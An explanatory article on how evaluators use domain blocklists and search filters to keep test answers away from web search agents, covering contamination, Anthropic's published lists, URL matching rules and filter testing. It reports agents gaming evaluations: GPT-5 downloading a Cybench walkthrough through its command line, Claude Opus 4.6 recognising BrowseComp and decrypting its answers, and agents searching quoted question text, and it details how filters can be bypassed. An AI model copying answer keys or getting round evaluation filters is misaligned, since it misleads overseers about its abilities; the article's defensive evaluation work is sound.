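# Domain blocklists and search filtering in AI agent evaluations

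## Why evaluators restrict the web when they test search agents

A search agent is a language model that answers a question by repeatedly searching the web and reading what it finds. AI companies and independent evaluators test these agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, and they often run the tests on the live web. But the questions and answers of many benchmarks are also on the web. An agent that finds them can copy the answer, and its score then overstates what it can do. So evaluators list websites and text patterns to keep from the agent during a test (domain blocklists), and they remove matching items from its search results (search filtering).

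### How a search agent works

*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) splits web search into two operations. The agent first uses a search tool to send a query to a search engine, which returns a ranked list of addresses, each with a snippet (a short extract from the page). It then uses a fetch tool to open some of those addresses and read their text. After each result, the model reasons over what it has gathered and decides whether to search again, open another page or give a final answer. The software that runs this process, called the harness, supplies the tools and records all the agent's reasoning, queries, results and pages read in a transcript.

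An early example of these steps comes from *WebGPT*, in which Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained OpenAI's GPT-3 model to use a text-only browser. The paper includes the agent's answer, with sources, to a test question about why people decided that certain words are "bad" and unfit for social settings. The model received the question and the current page as text and replied with commands. A search command sent its query to Bing and returned a page of results. Other commands opened a link, scrolled, or copied an extract into a list of references. For this question, the agent collected five extracts from three pages: a Vermont Public Radio piece, a University of Virginia news article and a page from the language-learning company Babbel. It then received the question again with the extracts and used them to write its answer. It answered that there was no single reason, though most such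 words touch on things like bathroom functions or insult people's religion, skin colour, ability or gender.

The question came from ELI5, a dataset of questions posted to the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". The reference answer to each question was the reply with the most votes, so a Bing search could find the Reddit thread containing both. Nakano and colleagues removed every search result and link that led to reddit.com or to the question-and-answer site quora.com. They also blocked any page that shared ten consecutive words with the question or the reference answer, and showed the model an error message instead. The question is sixteen words long, so this rule would have blocked a page on any site that reprinted it in full.

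### Benchmarks and their answer keys

A benchmark combines tasks with a way of grading them, normally an automatic one. NIST, the US standards institute, points out that both the tasks and the scoring have to capture what the evaluator meant to measure. When the tasks are questions, a program or a second language model compares the agent's replies with an answer key, a file of reference answers. Publishing the key lets anyone rerun the test and check a reported score, but it also puts the answers where a search agent can find them.

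Several tests that evaluators now give to search agents were first designed to measure knowledge and reasoning in models with no web access. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,500 questions from subject experts across dozens of fields, each with a clear, checkable answer that a quick internet search would not turn up, at least while the questions and answers stay off the open web. GPQA has 448 graduate-level science questions, which its makers called "Google-proof". SimpleQA has 4,326 short factual questions. The medical sets include MedQA, MedMCQA and the medical parts of MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. According to Wang and colleagues, exam-preparation sites and forums often reprint questions from the sets based on real medical exams, so these sets are unusually exposed.

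OpenAI's BrowseComp tests searching. Its 1,266 questions cover entertainment, science, history, politics and geography, according to *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025). The question writers started from a fact and combined several of its characteristics into a question, so that the fact would be hard to find but easy to verify. They also checked that the answer did not appear on the first page of results for five different Google searches, InfoQ (2025) reported, and aimed for problems that would take most people more than ten minutes.

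### Contamination in training and during the test

Evaluators had long worried about contamination in training, where test questions get into a model's training text and the model later recalls the answers instead of working them out. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) named a different problem, search-time contamination, in which an agent comes across test material on the web during the test. Either can happen without the other. A benchmark released after a model cannot have been in its training data, yet an agent can still find the answers online, as CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has pointed out.

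Wang and colleagues traced a case in which an agent called Tongyi Deep Research was working through a medical exam question and opened a page on the study-help site Chegg that gave the correct answer. The agent then abandoned its line of reasoning and adopted that answer. This is an answer leak, in which the retrieved text contains both the test question, or a close paraphrase, and its reference answer. A weaker form is the question-context leak, where the agent retrieves the question or the passage it was based on, but no answer. That can still narrow the search a good deal. For example, if the question writer worked from one journal article, an agent that finds the article has skipped most of the searching.

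A filter can reduce only search-time contamination, because it acts on what passes from the web to the agent. It can't remove what the model learned in training. A model may be able to answer a large share of a test from that knowledge alone. In *Glasseek*, Pang, Su and colleagues (2026) gave BrowseComp questions to models with no access to the web or to local files. GPT-5.5 answered up to 28% of them correctly, compared with an average of 1.5% for a group of much smaller open-weight models.

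A model that answers unaided may have memorised the test item, but it may also know a great deal or make a good guess from some of the clues, so the 28% is not a rate of training contamination. Pang and colleagues attribute the figure to the growing breadth of what models know. Even with a perfect filter, a good deal of a BrowseComp score would still reflect what the model remembers, and an evaluator would need new questions to remove that part.

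### Why the web stays on

The simplest way to stop an agent from finding the answers online is to cut off the web, and for some tests this is the right choice. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) describes an evaluation in which agents repair faults in real open-source software, a skill they can show offline. The researchers banned all web retrieval. They knew that agents would be unable to open the discussions or images linked in some fault reports, but they judged the risk of leaked answers to be worse.

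A search agent tested offline cannot show how well it searches. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) ran several models on BrowseComp with and without tools, and counted a question as solved if at least one of four attempts was right. Without tools, MiniMax M2.5 solved 44.5% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 20.4%. With tools, MiniMax solved 73.0%, a gain of 28.5 points, and DeepSeek solved 69.8%, a gain of 49.4. An evaluator who switched the web off would conclude that MiniMax was more than twice as good as DeepSeek, when they are about three points apart with the web on. The offline test measures what the models remember and misses DeepSeek's larger gain from searching.

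With unfiltered web access, a search agent can score higher because it finds evidence or because it finds the answer key. Subtracting its offline score from its online score gives only the combined gain. To measure the gain from finding evidence, the evaluator has to block access to the answer key while leaving the evidence available.

Removing too much from search results can also distort scores. Another *LiveBrowseComp* experiment, on a fixed collection of documents, left the search tool running but removed every document that supported the right answer. Six models averaged 26.1% with no tools, but only 6.2% with a search tool that could find only irrelevant or misleading documents. No sensible blocklist removes that much, but the result suggests that a filter that removes good sources along with the leaks could push a score below what the model can do from memory. Careless filtering can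 therefore cause an error in the opposite direction to the one caused by leaks.

### Blocklists, allowlists and containment

A blocklist is a list of address or text patterns, and the harness withholds any result that matches one. An allowlist lists the only sources the agent may reach. If someone posts a copy of the test on a site that nobody thought to list, the agent can still find it under a blocklist, whereas an allowlist would keep it out. But an allowlist also shuts out every useful page that its author didn't foresee. That changes the task in a test like BrowseComp, where the difficulty lies in finding an obscure page somewhere on the open web. This is a strong reason to use blocklists for search tests despite their gaps.

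For example, Pang and colleagues recently released a harness whose fetch tool blocks addresses known to host benchmarks, including dataset pages on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets and models. It also blocks any address that contains a benchmark's name. The harness's search tool applies the same rules to the agent's queries and to the results.

People who work on AI security use "containment" to mean keeping a system from reaching or damaging things outside its test environment, but in search filtering it has the more modest meaning of keeping test material out of what the agent reads. In November 2025 Hamin and Edelman, writing for CAISI, defined evaluation cheating as solving a task "in a way that subverts the validity of the measurement". This definition concerns the score, so it doesn't require harm to anyone and can apply to behaviour that would be fine outside a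 test. For example, a user who asks a question may be glad if the agent finds a page with the answer. If a filter fails during a test, the immediate damage is a misleading score.

Nobody should rely on a filter on the search and fetch tools as a security boundary, because it controls only what those tools return, and many agents can also run commands on a computer with its own internet connection. CAISI found that GPT-5 used its command line this way on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges from past competitions. The model downloaded a published walkthrough and extracted the secret string that counts as the solution. To stop that, an evaluator has to restrict the machine's network connection.

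### Where the practice came from

The Reddit and Quora rules in WebGPT date from December 2021, when few language models could search. Most benchmark makers still worried mainly about their tests ending up in training data. They put questions and answers on public sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub. Some embedded a canary string, a distinctive marker that lets developers find the test in their training data and remove it, and others put the files behind an access request. Neither precaution works well against a search agent, because anyone with access can upload an open copy. Han and colleagues found that third parties had done so with Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA, in some cases after removing the canary. Once companies started running search agents on these tests, the agents could reach the copies.

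*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), which OpenAI published in April 2025, instead put the restriction in the rules of the test. It asked agents to reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. The agents could browse the internet, which they needed for tasks such as downloading datasets. But each paper had its own list of prohibited sources, including the paper's original code and any other replication online, because the researchers wanted to know whether an agent could write the code itself. A monitoring program searched the logs for prohibited addresses after the run instead of blocking them during it, and people reviewed what it found. In 10 of 646 runs the agent had used a prohibited source, and the researchers scored those runs zero.

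Han and colleagues at the data company Scale AI named the problem in August 2025, when they reported that Perplexity's search agents had been retrieving copies of benchmarks from Hugging Face. The researchers asked developers to document their filters whenever they publish a score. Anthropic has since published the blocklist it used for Humanity's Last Exam in an appendix to Claude Sonnet 4.6's system card, which describes the model and its tests.

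## Deciding what to block

Before writing any blocklist patterns, an evaluator has to decide which pages the agent may use as evidence and which count as test material. Either kind may contain the right answer, so blocking every page that contains it would also block the evidence a search agent is supposed to find.

### Evidence and test material

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, when the model was tested on Humanity's Last Exam, a second model read every transcript and flagged runs that seemed to have taken an answer from sources that "directly discuss" the exam and some of its questions or answers. People then checked the flagged runs. Under this rule, a model may use a chemistry paper that happens to answer a chemistry question, but not a blog post that reprints the question as a sample of the exam.

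The rule misses one kind of page. Someone might post an exam question on a homework site without mentioning where it came from, and a tutor might answer it. Nothing on the page refers to the exam, yet it has both the question and the answer, which makes it an answer leak. An evaluator therefore needs two criteria, and should block a page that meets either one:

- The page contains a test question, or a close paraphrase, together with its answer.
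- The page is about the test, for example a copy of the dataset, a table of results or an article discussing the questions.

The second criterion also covers pages that contain no answers, such as news stories about the latest benchmark scores. Blocking them does little harm, because a story about an AI benchmark is seldom evidence for a question on Roman law or fish anatomy, and it saves the evaluator from reading each one to the end.

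A textbook page that states the answer while explaining its subject meets neither criterion, so it isn't blocked. But if the question writer copied an exercise from the book and the page prints the solution, the page meets the first criterion, even if its author never heard of the test. This matters most for benchmarks built from real examinations, such as the medical sets, because their test material can be older than the benchmark and a search for the benchmark's name won't find it.

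The article that a question writer worked from is a harder case, because whether to block it depends on what the test measures. In BrowseComp, the agent is meant to find that page, and blocking it could make the question unanswerable. *BioStudyBench* (Li, Karim and Gensbigler, 2026), by contrast, tests whether agents can match the findings of 25 recent biomedical studies by downloading and analysing public data. For most findings, an agent passes if its main estimate falls within the published study's 95% confidence interval. One of the studies, on magnesium in the blood and depression, reported an odds ratio of 0.92. An agent that opened that study could copy the number without analysing anything, so the source article is the answer key here, as the original code is in PaperBench.

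BrowseComp is supposed to measure whether an agent can follow clues to a source article. An agent that opens a dataset page naming the article beside the question has skipped that work. The evaluator should block the dataset page and record the visit as a possible question-context leak, but leave the article unblocked.

Humanity's Last Exam falls somewhere in between. An agent that looks up the research article behind one of its questions shows neither knowledge nor reasoning on that question. Under Anthropic's rule, the article still counts as evidence. Scores on the exam with web access therefore combine reasoning with skill at finding published results, even if all test material is blocked.

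A paper that prints one sample question and its answer can raise a score by at most 0.04 percentage points on Humanity's Last Exam and 0.08 on BrowseComp, which has about half as many questions. A full copy of the dataset could supply every answer, so blocking full copies is the higher priority. The paper still belongs on the blocklist, since it is irrelevant to nearly all the other questions. If a benchmark includes questions about AI research, however, the paper may be real evidence for another question. The evaluator can then block it only for the task whose answer it prints.

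### What two published lists contain

Anthropic's February 2026 blocklist for Humanity's Last Exam, printed in an appendix to the Claude Opus 4.6 system card, has 27 patterns. The July blocklist for BrowseComp, in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, has 14. For both tests, the harness blocks any URL that contains one of the patterns. For BrowseComp, it also blocks any page that mentions the test by name.

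| Kind of entry | Humanity's Last Exam, February 2026 | BrowseComp, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The test's own pages and its makers' sites | 3: the exam's website, and two patterns for Scale AI | 2: OpenAI's code repository and the matching storage address |
| Dataset hosts | 2: Hugging Face, under its long and short addresses | 2: the same |
| Study-help sites | 3: Filo, Studocu, Course Hero | none |
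| Other whole sites | 2: Promptfoo (software for testing language models) and Qiita (a Japanese site for programmers) | 1 |
| Fragments of the test's name | 2: "last-exam" and "hle-exam" | 1: "browsecomp" |
| Papers and documents | 9 | 6 |
| Single posts and articles | 6 | 2 |

The BrowseComp list includes the storage address even though the answers OpenAI published for this test are encrypted. An encrypted answer key is test material like any other, because a model may be able to decrypt it. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases where the model recognised the test and decrypted its answers.

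Study-help sites appear only on the list for Humanity's Last Exam, probably because its questions, unlike BrowseComp's puzzles, resemble the exam questions that people post to such sites. An evaluator can use the same reasoning for a new test by asking who, apart from AI researchers, might have a reason to post the questions.

Blocking addresses that contain a fragment of the test's name can catch copies that nobody has found yet, if the uploader kept the name in the address. This works best for tests with unusual names. "Browsecomp" is unlikely to appear in an unrelated address, but "hle", the usual abbreviation of Humanity's Last Exam, also appears in "athlete". Anthropic's two longer fragments avoid that problem but miss copies whose address uses only "hle".

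Six of the nine patterns for papers and documents on the February list cover only two papers on the preprint server arXiv, because each paper has separate addresses for its abstract, PDF and web version. On the July lists, Anthropic replaced each such set with a single pattern, the paper's identification number. This covers all three addresses and any copy on another site that has the number in its address. For BrowseComp, Anthropic listed the numbers of the benchmark's own paper and three others.

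The remaining entries are individual posts and articles. Those for Humanity's Last Exam include a post on X, a Hacker News discussion, two Medium essays and an article from the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr. Those for BrowseComp are a page of study notes on search systems and a ZDNet story about OpenAI's results on the test.

### Whole sites or single pages

Anthropic blocks all of Hugging Face, but only specific papers on arXiv and specific posts on Medium and X. Its July lists also block only specific repositories on GitHub. The appendices don't explain these choices, but they would make sense if Anthropic considered how many undiscovered copies a site is likely to hold and how much evidence the agent would lose if the whole site were blocked.

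Anyone can upload a copy of a benchmark to Hugging Face under any name, so an evaluator who blocked copies one by one would keep missing new ones. An agent loses little if the whole site is blocked, because most questions in Humanity's Last Exam have nothing to do with AI models or datasets. ModelScope, a similar Chinese site, was added to the blocklist in July. Blocking all of arXiv is harder to justify, because it holds much of the evidence for physics and mathematics questions and only a handful of its papers are known to contain test material.

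Blocking a single page can be too narrow. Anthropic's July list for Humanity's Last Exam includes one saved page on the web archive Archive.today. By September, in the system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic listed the entire archive under seven addresses. An archive that has saved one blocked page may well have saved others. Over the same period, the number of entries for Hugging Face mirrors, which provide its content at other addresses, rose from one to seven. The September list also includes code-search sites, a translation service and a service that converts web pages to plain text. These contain no test material of their own, but an agent can use them to read pages that do.

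A whole-site entry is also easier to maintain than entries for single pages. The same paper may be on a preprint server, a publisher's site, a conference site and its author's home page, and each copy needs its own pattern. If an evaluator blocks single pages, it helps to look for all the copies at once instead of waiting for an agent to find the next one.

### Lists made for a single task

A blocklist for a whole benchmark blocks the same pages for every question. That works for copies of the dataset, which are never legitimate evidence. It works less well when each task has its own answer key in the literature, as in BioStudyBench.

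Li and colleagues gave every task its own blocklist, which contains the source paper's DOI (a permanent identifier for a publication), its identifiers in the PubMed and PubMed Central databases, and its addresses on the publisher's site. They modelled this on PaperBench's lists of prohibited repositories. The rest of the medical literature has to stay accessible because agents need it for variable definitions, codebooks (which explain what the values in a dataset stand for) and the conventions of earlier studies. In the magnesium task, for example, an agent could reasonably look up how earlier researchers had used the same health survey to measure depression.

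Blocking the source paper by its identifiers doesn't block other papers that repeat its result. A review or commentary may quote the odds ratio in its abstract, and nobody can list in advance every paper that will cite a study. Li and colleagues therefore added a date rule, under which the literature tools returned only records from before each task's cutoff date. All 25 studies first appeared between July and September 2026. The tools also removed links to papers that cited a given record. In 17,429 tool calls, they returned 8,071 records, none dated after the cutoff, so the date rule worked as intended. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the rule can't guarantee that every older source is free of answers. For instance, a finding might have appeared earlier in a conference abstract.

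The date rule suits this benchmark because its answers are new. It would not help with a BrowseComp question about a fact that has been online for twenty years, where the evaluator still has to block the test material itself.

Lists for single tasks also depend on good records. With 25 tasks, each built from one known paper, a program can collect most of the identifiers. To do the same for all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, an evaluator would have to know which source, if any, each question writer had used. Designers of new benchmarks can make this much easier by recording the source of every question when it is written, along with any preprint or other early version of that source. Early versions are common enough to matter. Li and colleagues dropped 95 candidate studies because an earlier preprint existed.

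### Why the lists keep growing

Judging by its address, one of the Medium essays on the February list is about the Chinese company DeepSeek and a trillion-dollar fall in share prices. The July list for Humanity's Last Exam includes a page from the shopping site AliExpress and a 40-character string of the sort that identifies one version of a file in a code repository. These look like entries that someone added after seeing an agent read test material there, because it is hard to believe that anyone would have predicted them.

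That is an inference from the addresses. The appendices give no reasons for individual entries, and Anthropic's staff may have found some of the pages by searching for the exam's name. The evidence for BrowseComp is direct. In March 2026 Anthropic ran an improved check on an earlier test of Opus 4.6, in which several agents had shared the work on each question. The check flagged 11 questions whose answers the agents had reached by an unintended route. Anthropic updated the blocklist and reran those questions with the leaks removed, and the agents still got 8 right.

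The growth of the lists fits this account. Anthropic's published blocklist for Humanity's Last Exam had 27 patterns in February, 54 in July and 73 in September.

If much of a list comes from past leaks, it reflects the agents and search engines its author has used. Another agent will phrase its queries differently and may reach pages that Anthropic's models never opened. An evaluator who copies the list gets a useful start, but can expect to find new leaks in the first few runs.

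Copying only the most recent version is also a mistake. Anthropic's September list for Humanity's Last Exam no longer has the two name fragments or any of the arXiv numbers, so someone who used it alone would leave the exam's own arXiv paper unblocked. The appendix doesn't explain the change, and Anthropic may have moved those rules to another part of its harness. It is safer to merge the versions and then remove what the new test doesn't need.

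### Compiling a first list

Evaluators can do much of this work before the first run, using the entries on the published lists as a guide to where to look. The following order puts the largest leaks first.

1. **Write down the rule.** State what counts as test material for this test, including whether agents may open the articles that the question writers used.
2. **Add the official locations.** These are the test's website, its dataset page, its code repository, the storage address of its files and every version of its paper. If other evaluators have published lists for the same test, merge them in.
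3. **Search for the exact questions.** Put a distinctive run of eight or ten words in quotation marks, and use the search engine that the agent will use, because another engine may have indexed different pages. If the test is too long to check in full, take a random sample. Finding no copies of 100 sampled questions still leaves room for about 3% of the test to be online, which would be 75 questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Skip this step for a private test, because each query hands a question to the search company.
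4. **Search for the test's name.** Try the full name and the abbreviation, together with words like "answer" and "example question". Anthropic names academic papers, blog posts and GitHub issues as places where BrowseComp answers have leaked. Its lists also include Japanese and Chinese sites, so it is worth repeating the search in other languages.
5. **Search for the authors.** The test's makers may have shown sample questions in talks or on their own websites, and the people who wrote individual questions may have posted them with solutions.
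6. **Choose a pattern for each page found.** Use the whole site if it probably holds more copies and the agent can do without it. Otherwise use an identifier, such as a DOI or an arXiv number, or the address of the single page. Look for mirrors and other copies at the same time.
7. **Record the reason.** Beside each pattern, note the date, what the page contained and which questions it affected.

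The notes in the last step are easy to skip, and the published lists don't include them. Without notes, a later evaluator can't tell whether an entry like the AliExpress page is still needed, or whether a pattern blocks more than its author intended.

A trial run on a small part of the test will usually reveal more entries to add, and so will each full run. When a new leak turns up, the evaluator should add the pattern and rerun the affected questions, as Anthropic did with the 11 BrowseComp questions. Each version of the list needs a number or a date. If entries are added halfway through a comparison of two models, the second is tested with a stricter filter, so the evaluator should also rerun the affected questions on the first.

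## Where the filter acts and how it matches

A search agent can come across test material in its search results, on a page it opens or in a file that its own code downloads, so the harness has to apply the blocklist in all three places. The information available for matching varies from only the agent's query before a search to the full text of a page after a fetch.

The Glasseek filter, which Pang and colleagues released in October 2026, checks search queries, search results and the addresses the agent fetches. It also restricts which files the agent can read on its host computer. The filter is a plug-in for Hermes-agent, an open-source program for running agents. The search tool gets the top ten Google results for each query through the Serper service, and the fetch tool gets the text of a page through Jina Reader.

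### The query

A query filter can check only the agent's search terms. Glasseek checks them for words that identify a benchmark and for sites on its blocklist, so it blocks a search for "BrowseComp answers" or one limited to Hugging Face.

A keyword rule that blocks queries naming a benchmark doesn't stop an agent that searches for the question itself. In one run that Pang and colleagues describe, the agent guessed that its question came from a benchmark and searched for phrases from the question in quotation marks. The query didn't name a benchmark, so a keyword rule would have let it through. The evaluator could also refuse any query that repeats a long phrase from the question, but a human researcher might well type the same query and find good evidence with it. An agent can also find a copy of the test by accident while looking up a single clue. A query filter is therefore worth having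 only in addition to the other filters.

### The search results

The harness can compare each result's address with the blocklist, look for forbidden words in its title and snippet, and remove any matches before the agent reads them.

If an evaluator blocks only the fetch tool, the agent can still read search snippets, and a snippet can contain the answer, so the agent may not need to open the page. Search engines usually take the snippet from the part of the page that best fits the query. On a dataset page, the answer is often right beside the question, so a query that resembles the question can return a snippet containing both. In two of the runs that Pang and colleagues describe, a search result displayed the labelled answer.

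Filtering only the search results isn't enough. An agent can still open a page that never appeared in its results by following a link from another page or using an address from its training data. A results filter also lets through a page that isn't on the blocklist if its snippet shows nothing suspicious.

Some commercial search services let customers exclude domains, and Google users can do so by putting a minus sign before `site:` in a query. If the service leaves out the whole result, the title and snippet go with it. Before relying on this, an evaluator should check whether an exclusion covers subdomains and, if the service also summarizes its results, whether the summary draws on excluded sites. A list of domains can't express a rule about a single paper or a word in the text, so the harness still needs its own filter.

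### The fetched address

A filter on the fetch tool checks the requested address against the blocklist before opening the page, whether the address is remembered or comes from a link or search result. But the page may come from a different address, because many addresses redirect to others. For example, `hf.co` redirects to `huggingface.co`. Shortened links and DOI links also redirect, and they may have nothing in common with the address they lead to.

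The harness should check the requested address, any redirects and the final address. If it checked only the final address, it could miss a paper blocked by DOI, because the pattern matches the DOI link but may not match the publisher's page the link leads to.

Checking where redirects lead is harder when an outside service opens the page, as Jina Reader does for Glasseek. The service may follow redirects itself and return only the text. The evaluator then has to use a service that reports the final address or resolve the redirects before passing the address on.

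If the reply to a blocked request mentions a benchmark, the agent can work out that it is being tested. A plain message that the page is unavailable avoids this, but the harness then needs to record the real reason in its log.

### The text of the page

The harness can search a page's text once the fetch tool has retrieved it. Anthropic's July rule for BrowseComp withholds any search result or fetched page whose content includes the string "browsecomp", regardless of case.

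The rule covers pages that no one has listed, such as a new blog post about the test or a paper on its author's home page. It also works on archived copies whose addresses don't include the original address, and on most translations, because translators usually keep the name unchanged. Because the name is so unusual, the rule seldom removes evidence by mistake.

A filter that searches for the name "BrowseComp" misses pages that reprint a question and its answer without naming the test. It also misses the name when it is written as "Browse Comp", split across two lines in a PDF, or shown only in an image.

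WebGPT's rule looked for ten consecutive words from the question or answer. It can catch copies of a benchmark that don't mention its name, but it misses paraphrases and translations. It can also block good evidence, such as a poem that the question quotes. That should be rare for BrowseComp, because its questions describe facts indirectly and are unlikely to share ten consecutive words with a source article. Matching on the benchmark's name fails on different pages, so an evaluator can sensibly use both rules.

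Other tests have names that are harder to match. The abbreviation "hle" is unsuitable for matching either page text or addresses. The full name, Humanity's Last Exam, contains an apostrophe, which may be straight on one site and curly on another. Shortening the pattern to "last exam" avoids the apostrophe but also blocks students' posts about their last exam. A better solution is to convert all apostrophes to one form and then search for the full name.

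The harness has to apply a text rule to the whole page before anything shortens it. In several of Pang and colleagues' published transcripts, the fetch tool took both an address and a goal, such as finding the ground-truth answer to a question. If such a tool returns only the passage that fits the goal, that passage may contain the answer without the name of the test. The same can happen when the tool returns a long document in parts. With search results, the rule can check only the title and snippet unless the harness downloads the page behind each result.

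### Code and local files

In the July tests on Humanity's Last Exam and BrowseComp, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5 web search, web fetch, code execution and programmatic tool calling. With programmatic tool calling, the model writes code that calls the tools and processes their results. A filter that checks only the text reaching the model would miss a result that the code has already read and reduced to one line. Building the filter into the tools is safer because the code then never receives the blocked text. For Humanity's Last Exam, Anthropic applied its blocklist to both the search and fetch tools.

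Code that can open its own internet connection, as GPT-5's code could on Cybench, bypasses both tools. The simplest remedy is to run the code without a connection. If the task requires a connection, for example to install software, the evaluator can allow a few named hosts and block all others.

The usual blocklist is hard to apply to this connection because most web traffic is encrypted. A filter on the network can normally read the host name but not the rest of the address or the page, so it can block all of Hugging Face but can't block one arXiv paper and allow the others. To block only that paper, the evaluator would have to route the traffic through a proxy that decrypts it and applies the full set of rules.

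Answers may also be on the agent's own computer. The harness uses the answer key to grade replies, and an agent that can run commands may be able to open the file. Pang and colleagues restricted file permissions for this reason. Keeping the answer key on a different machine and grading there after the run would remove the problem.

Their agent could also delegate parts of the task to sub-agents, which are further copies of the model. An evaluator who allows this must give each sub-agent the same filtered tools and file permissions.

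### How Anthropic's rule matches an address

In February, Anthropic published its matching rule along with its blocklist for Humanity's Last Exam. The harness compares each address with each pattern as follows:

1. Remove every forward slash from both.
2. Change both to lower case.
3. Block the address if the pattern now appears anywhere in it.

For example, the address `hf.co/datasets/Example/HLE-Copy` becomes `hf.codatasetsexamplehle-copy`, which contains the pattern `hf.co`, so the harness blocks it. Changing everything to lower case prevents capitals in the address or the blocklist from affecting the match. The card gives no reason for removing the slashes, but it may be so that a doubled slash can't prevent a match.

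Because the pattern can appear anywhere in an address, the rule also blocks many archived copies. The Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's collection of saved web pages, puts a page's original address at the end of the saved copy's address. A saved copy of the exam's website might be at `web.archive.org/web/2025/lastexam.ai`, which contains the pattern `lastexam.ai`, so the list needs no separate entry for the archive. The rule misses archives that give each saved page a short code, and Google's translation service, which replaces the dots in a host's name with hyphens, so those need their own entries.

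The same looseness leads to mistakes, since the pattern `hf.co` is part of `hf.com` and so blocks any host whose name ends in "hf.com", whoever owns it. Anthropic's entries for Scale AI, `://scale.com` and `.scale.com`, avoid half of this problem by restricting what can come before the name. In a full address, the host comes directly after "://", so the first pattern requires the host's name to start with "scale.com". The second covers subdomains, such as `www.scale.com`. Neither matches `autoscale.com`, where the letter before "scale" is an "o".

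Under this rule, a pattern also can't mark the end of a host's name, so `hf.co` blocks `hf.com` too. Writing the pattern as `hf.co/` doesn't prevent this, because the first step removes the slash.

Removing slashes can also join unrelated words. The list for BrowseComp uses the same rule and includes the pattern `browsecomp`. If a business directory keeps its company pages under `/browse/companies`, removing the slashes produces `browsecompanies`, which contains `browsecomp`, so the harness blocks all of those pages. A music library with a `/browse/composers` section would have the same problem. A BrowseComp question may depend on obscure reference pages like these.

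Patterns that combine a host with a path tend to block too little. The February patterns for the exam's own paper all begin with `arxiv.org`, so they miss the same paper on alphaXiv, a site where people discuss arXiv papers. The pattern Anthropic adopted in July is just the paper's arXiv number, which matches the paper on both sites.

The July list also has two patterns for a GitHub repository called DEER. One begins with `github.com/` and the other with `github.com/repos/`, which programs use to request information about a repository. Neither pattern matches `raw.githubusercontent.com`, the host GitHub uses to serve raw files. A pattern containing only the owner's name and the repository's name would match all of these addresses.

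Addresses can also contain codes in place of ordinary characters. For example, when one address is embedded in another, its slashes often appear as `%2F`. The published rule doesn't decode these codes. A pattern without slashes, such as `huggingface.co`, still matches, but a pattern with a path doesn't, because the address still contains `%2F` where the pattern has no characters. Decoding the address before the first step would fix this.

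### Matching hosts instead

The usual alternative is to extract the host from the address and compare it with a list of hosts. Exact host matching blocks an address only if its host is on the list. A common variant also blocks subdomains of listed hosts. The table applies both methods and the February rule to the same addresses, shown without their https prefix. The host lists contain `hf.co`, `scale.com` and `lastexam.ai`.

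| Address | Correct action | February substring rule | Exact host | Host and subdomains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `hf.co/datasets/Example/HLE-Copy` | block | blocks | blocks | blocks |
| `examplehf.com` | allow | **blocks** | allows | allows |
| `autoscale.com` | allow | allows | allows | allows |
| `www.scale.com` | block | blocks | **allows** | blocks |
| `web.archive.org/web/2025/lastexam.ai` | block | blocks | **allows** | **allows** |
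| The exam's paper on arXiv | block | blocks | **allows** | **allows** |
| The same paper on alphaXiv | block | **allows** | **allows** | **allows** |

The errors are in bold. Host matching never confuses two sites with similar names, but it can't target one paper on a large site and it misses an address embedded in another. Exact matching is especially fragile because adding "www." defeats it. Substring matching is the safer of the two for preventing leaks, though it also blocks some pages that should be allowed.

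An evaluator can use different matching methods for different entries in the list. Entries for whole sites can match the host and its subdomains, and the harness can apply the same test to any address embedded in the requested one. Identifiers and fragments of the test's name can match anywhere in the address, with the slashes left in place so that `/browse/companies` gets through. This takes a little more code than Anthropic's three steps, but it gets every row of the table right if the list includes the paper's number.

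The matching method also matters to anyone who borrows a list. In September, Anthropic listed Scale AI as plain `scale.com`, which is precise with host matching. Under the February rule, it would also block `grayscale.com`, the site of a cryptocurrency fund manager. Another September entry, `archive.li`, belongs to Archive.today, but under the February rule it would also block any host that begins with `archive.library`, a likely name for a university's historical collection. Before using borrowed patterns, an evaluator should find out which matching rule they were written for, or rewrite them for the new harness.

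### Testing the filter before a run

A programmer can check the matching rule on its own in a few minutes. That check won't reveal a redirect that the fetch service hides or a snippet that the search tool doesn't check, so the evaluator should also send test requests through the same tools that the agent will use. These requests need to include pages that the filter must block and pages that it must allow.

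1. **Listed pages.** For every pattern, request at least one page that it should block. Try variants of some addresses: with and without "www.", in capitals, through a shortened link, and as an archived copy.
2. **Search results.** Repeat a query that returns a leaked page when the filter is off. Read exactly what the agent would receive, including titles, snippets and any summary.
3. **Text rules.** Put a harmless page on a site that the evaluator controls, with an invented question and answer and the name of the test. Its address should match nothing on the blocklist, so only the text rule can stop it. Make a second page without the name to test any rule based on the wording of the question, and temporarily treat the invented question as part of the test. Real test questions should never go on these pages, because a search engine might index them.
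4. **Code and files.** From the agent's command line, try to download a listed page and open the answer key. Repeat this from a sub-agent if the harness allows them.
5. **Ordinary pages.** Request pages that resemble the patterns but have nothing to do with the test, such as `autoscale.com`, a `/browse/companies` page and an unrelated arXiv paper. Add some pages that agents have used as evidence in correct answers.

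If earlier transcripts are available, they provide a much larger sample of ordinary pages. A program can collect every address that agents opened in those runs and apply the new rules to them without fetching anything. Someone then reads the pages that the rules would block. If agents opened 20,000 pages and the rules block 60, one person can check all 60 in an afternoon. Any that were blocked wrongly show which patterns are too broad. Testing text rules also requires the saved text of the pages.

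A leaked page that gets through is a reason to postpone the run. A wrongly blocked page is less serious if no question depends on it, but the evaluator should still narrow the pattern if that is easy. A single new pattern can cause either error, so the whole test is worth repeating whenever the list, the search service or the fetch service changes.

Leaked pages sometimes disappear from the web, and a missing page looks much like a blocked one to the agent, so a filter that has stopped working could seem to pass the test. The evaluator should first fetch each page with the filter off to confirm that it still exists, then fetch it with the filter on and check the log to see which pattern blocked it.

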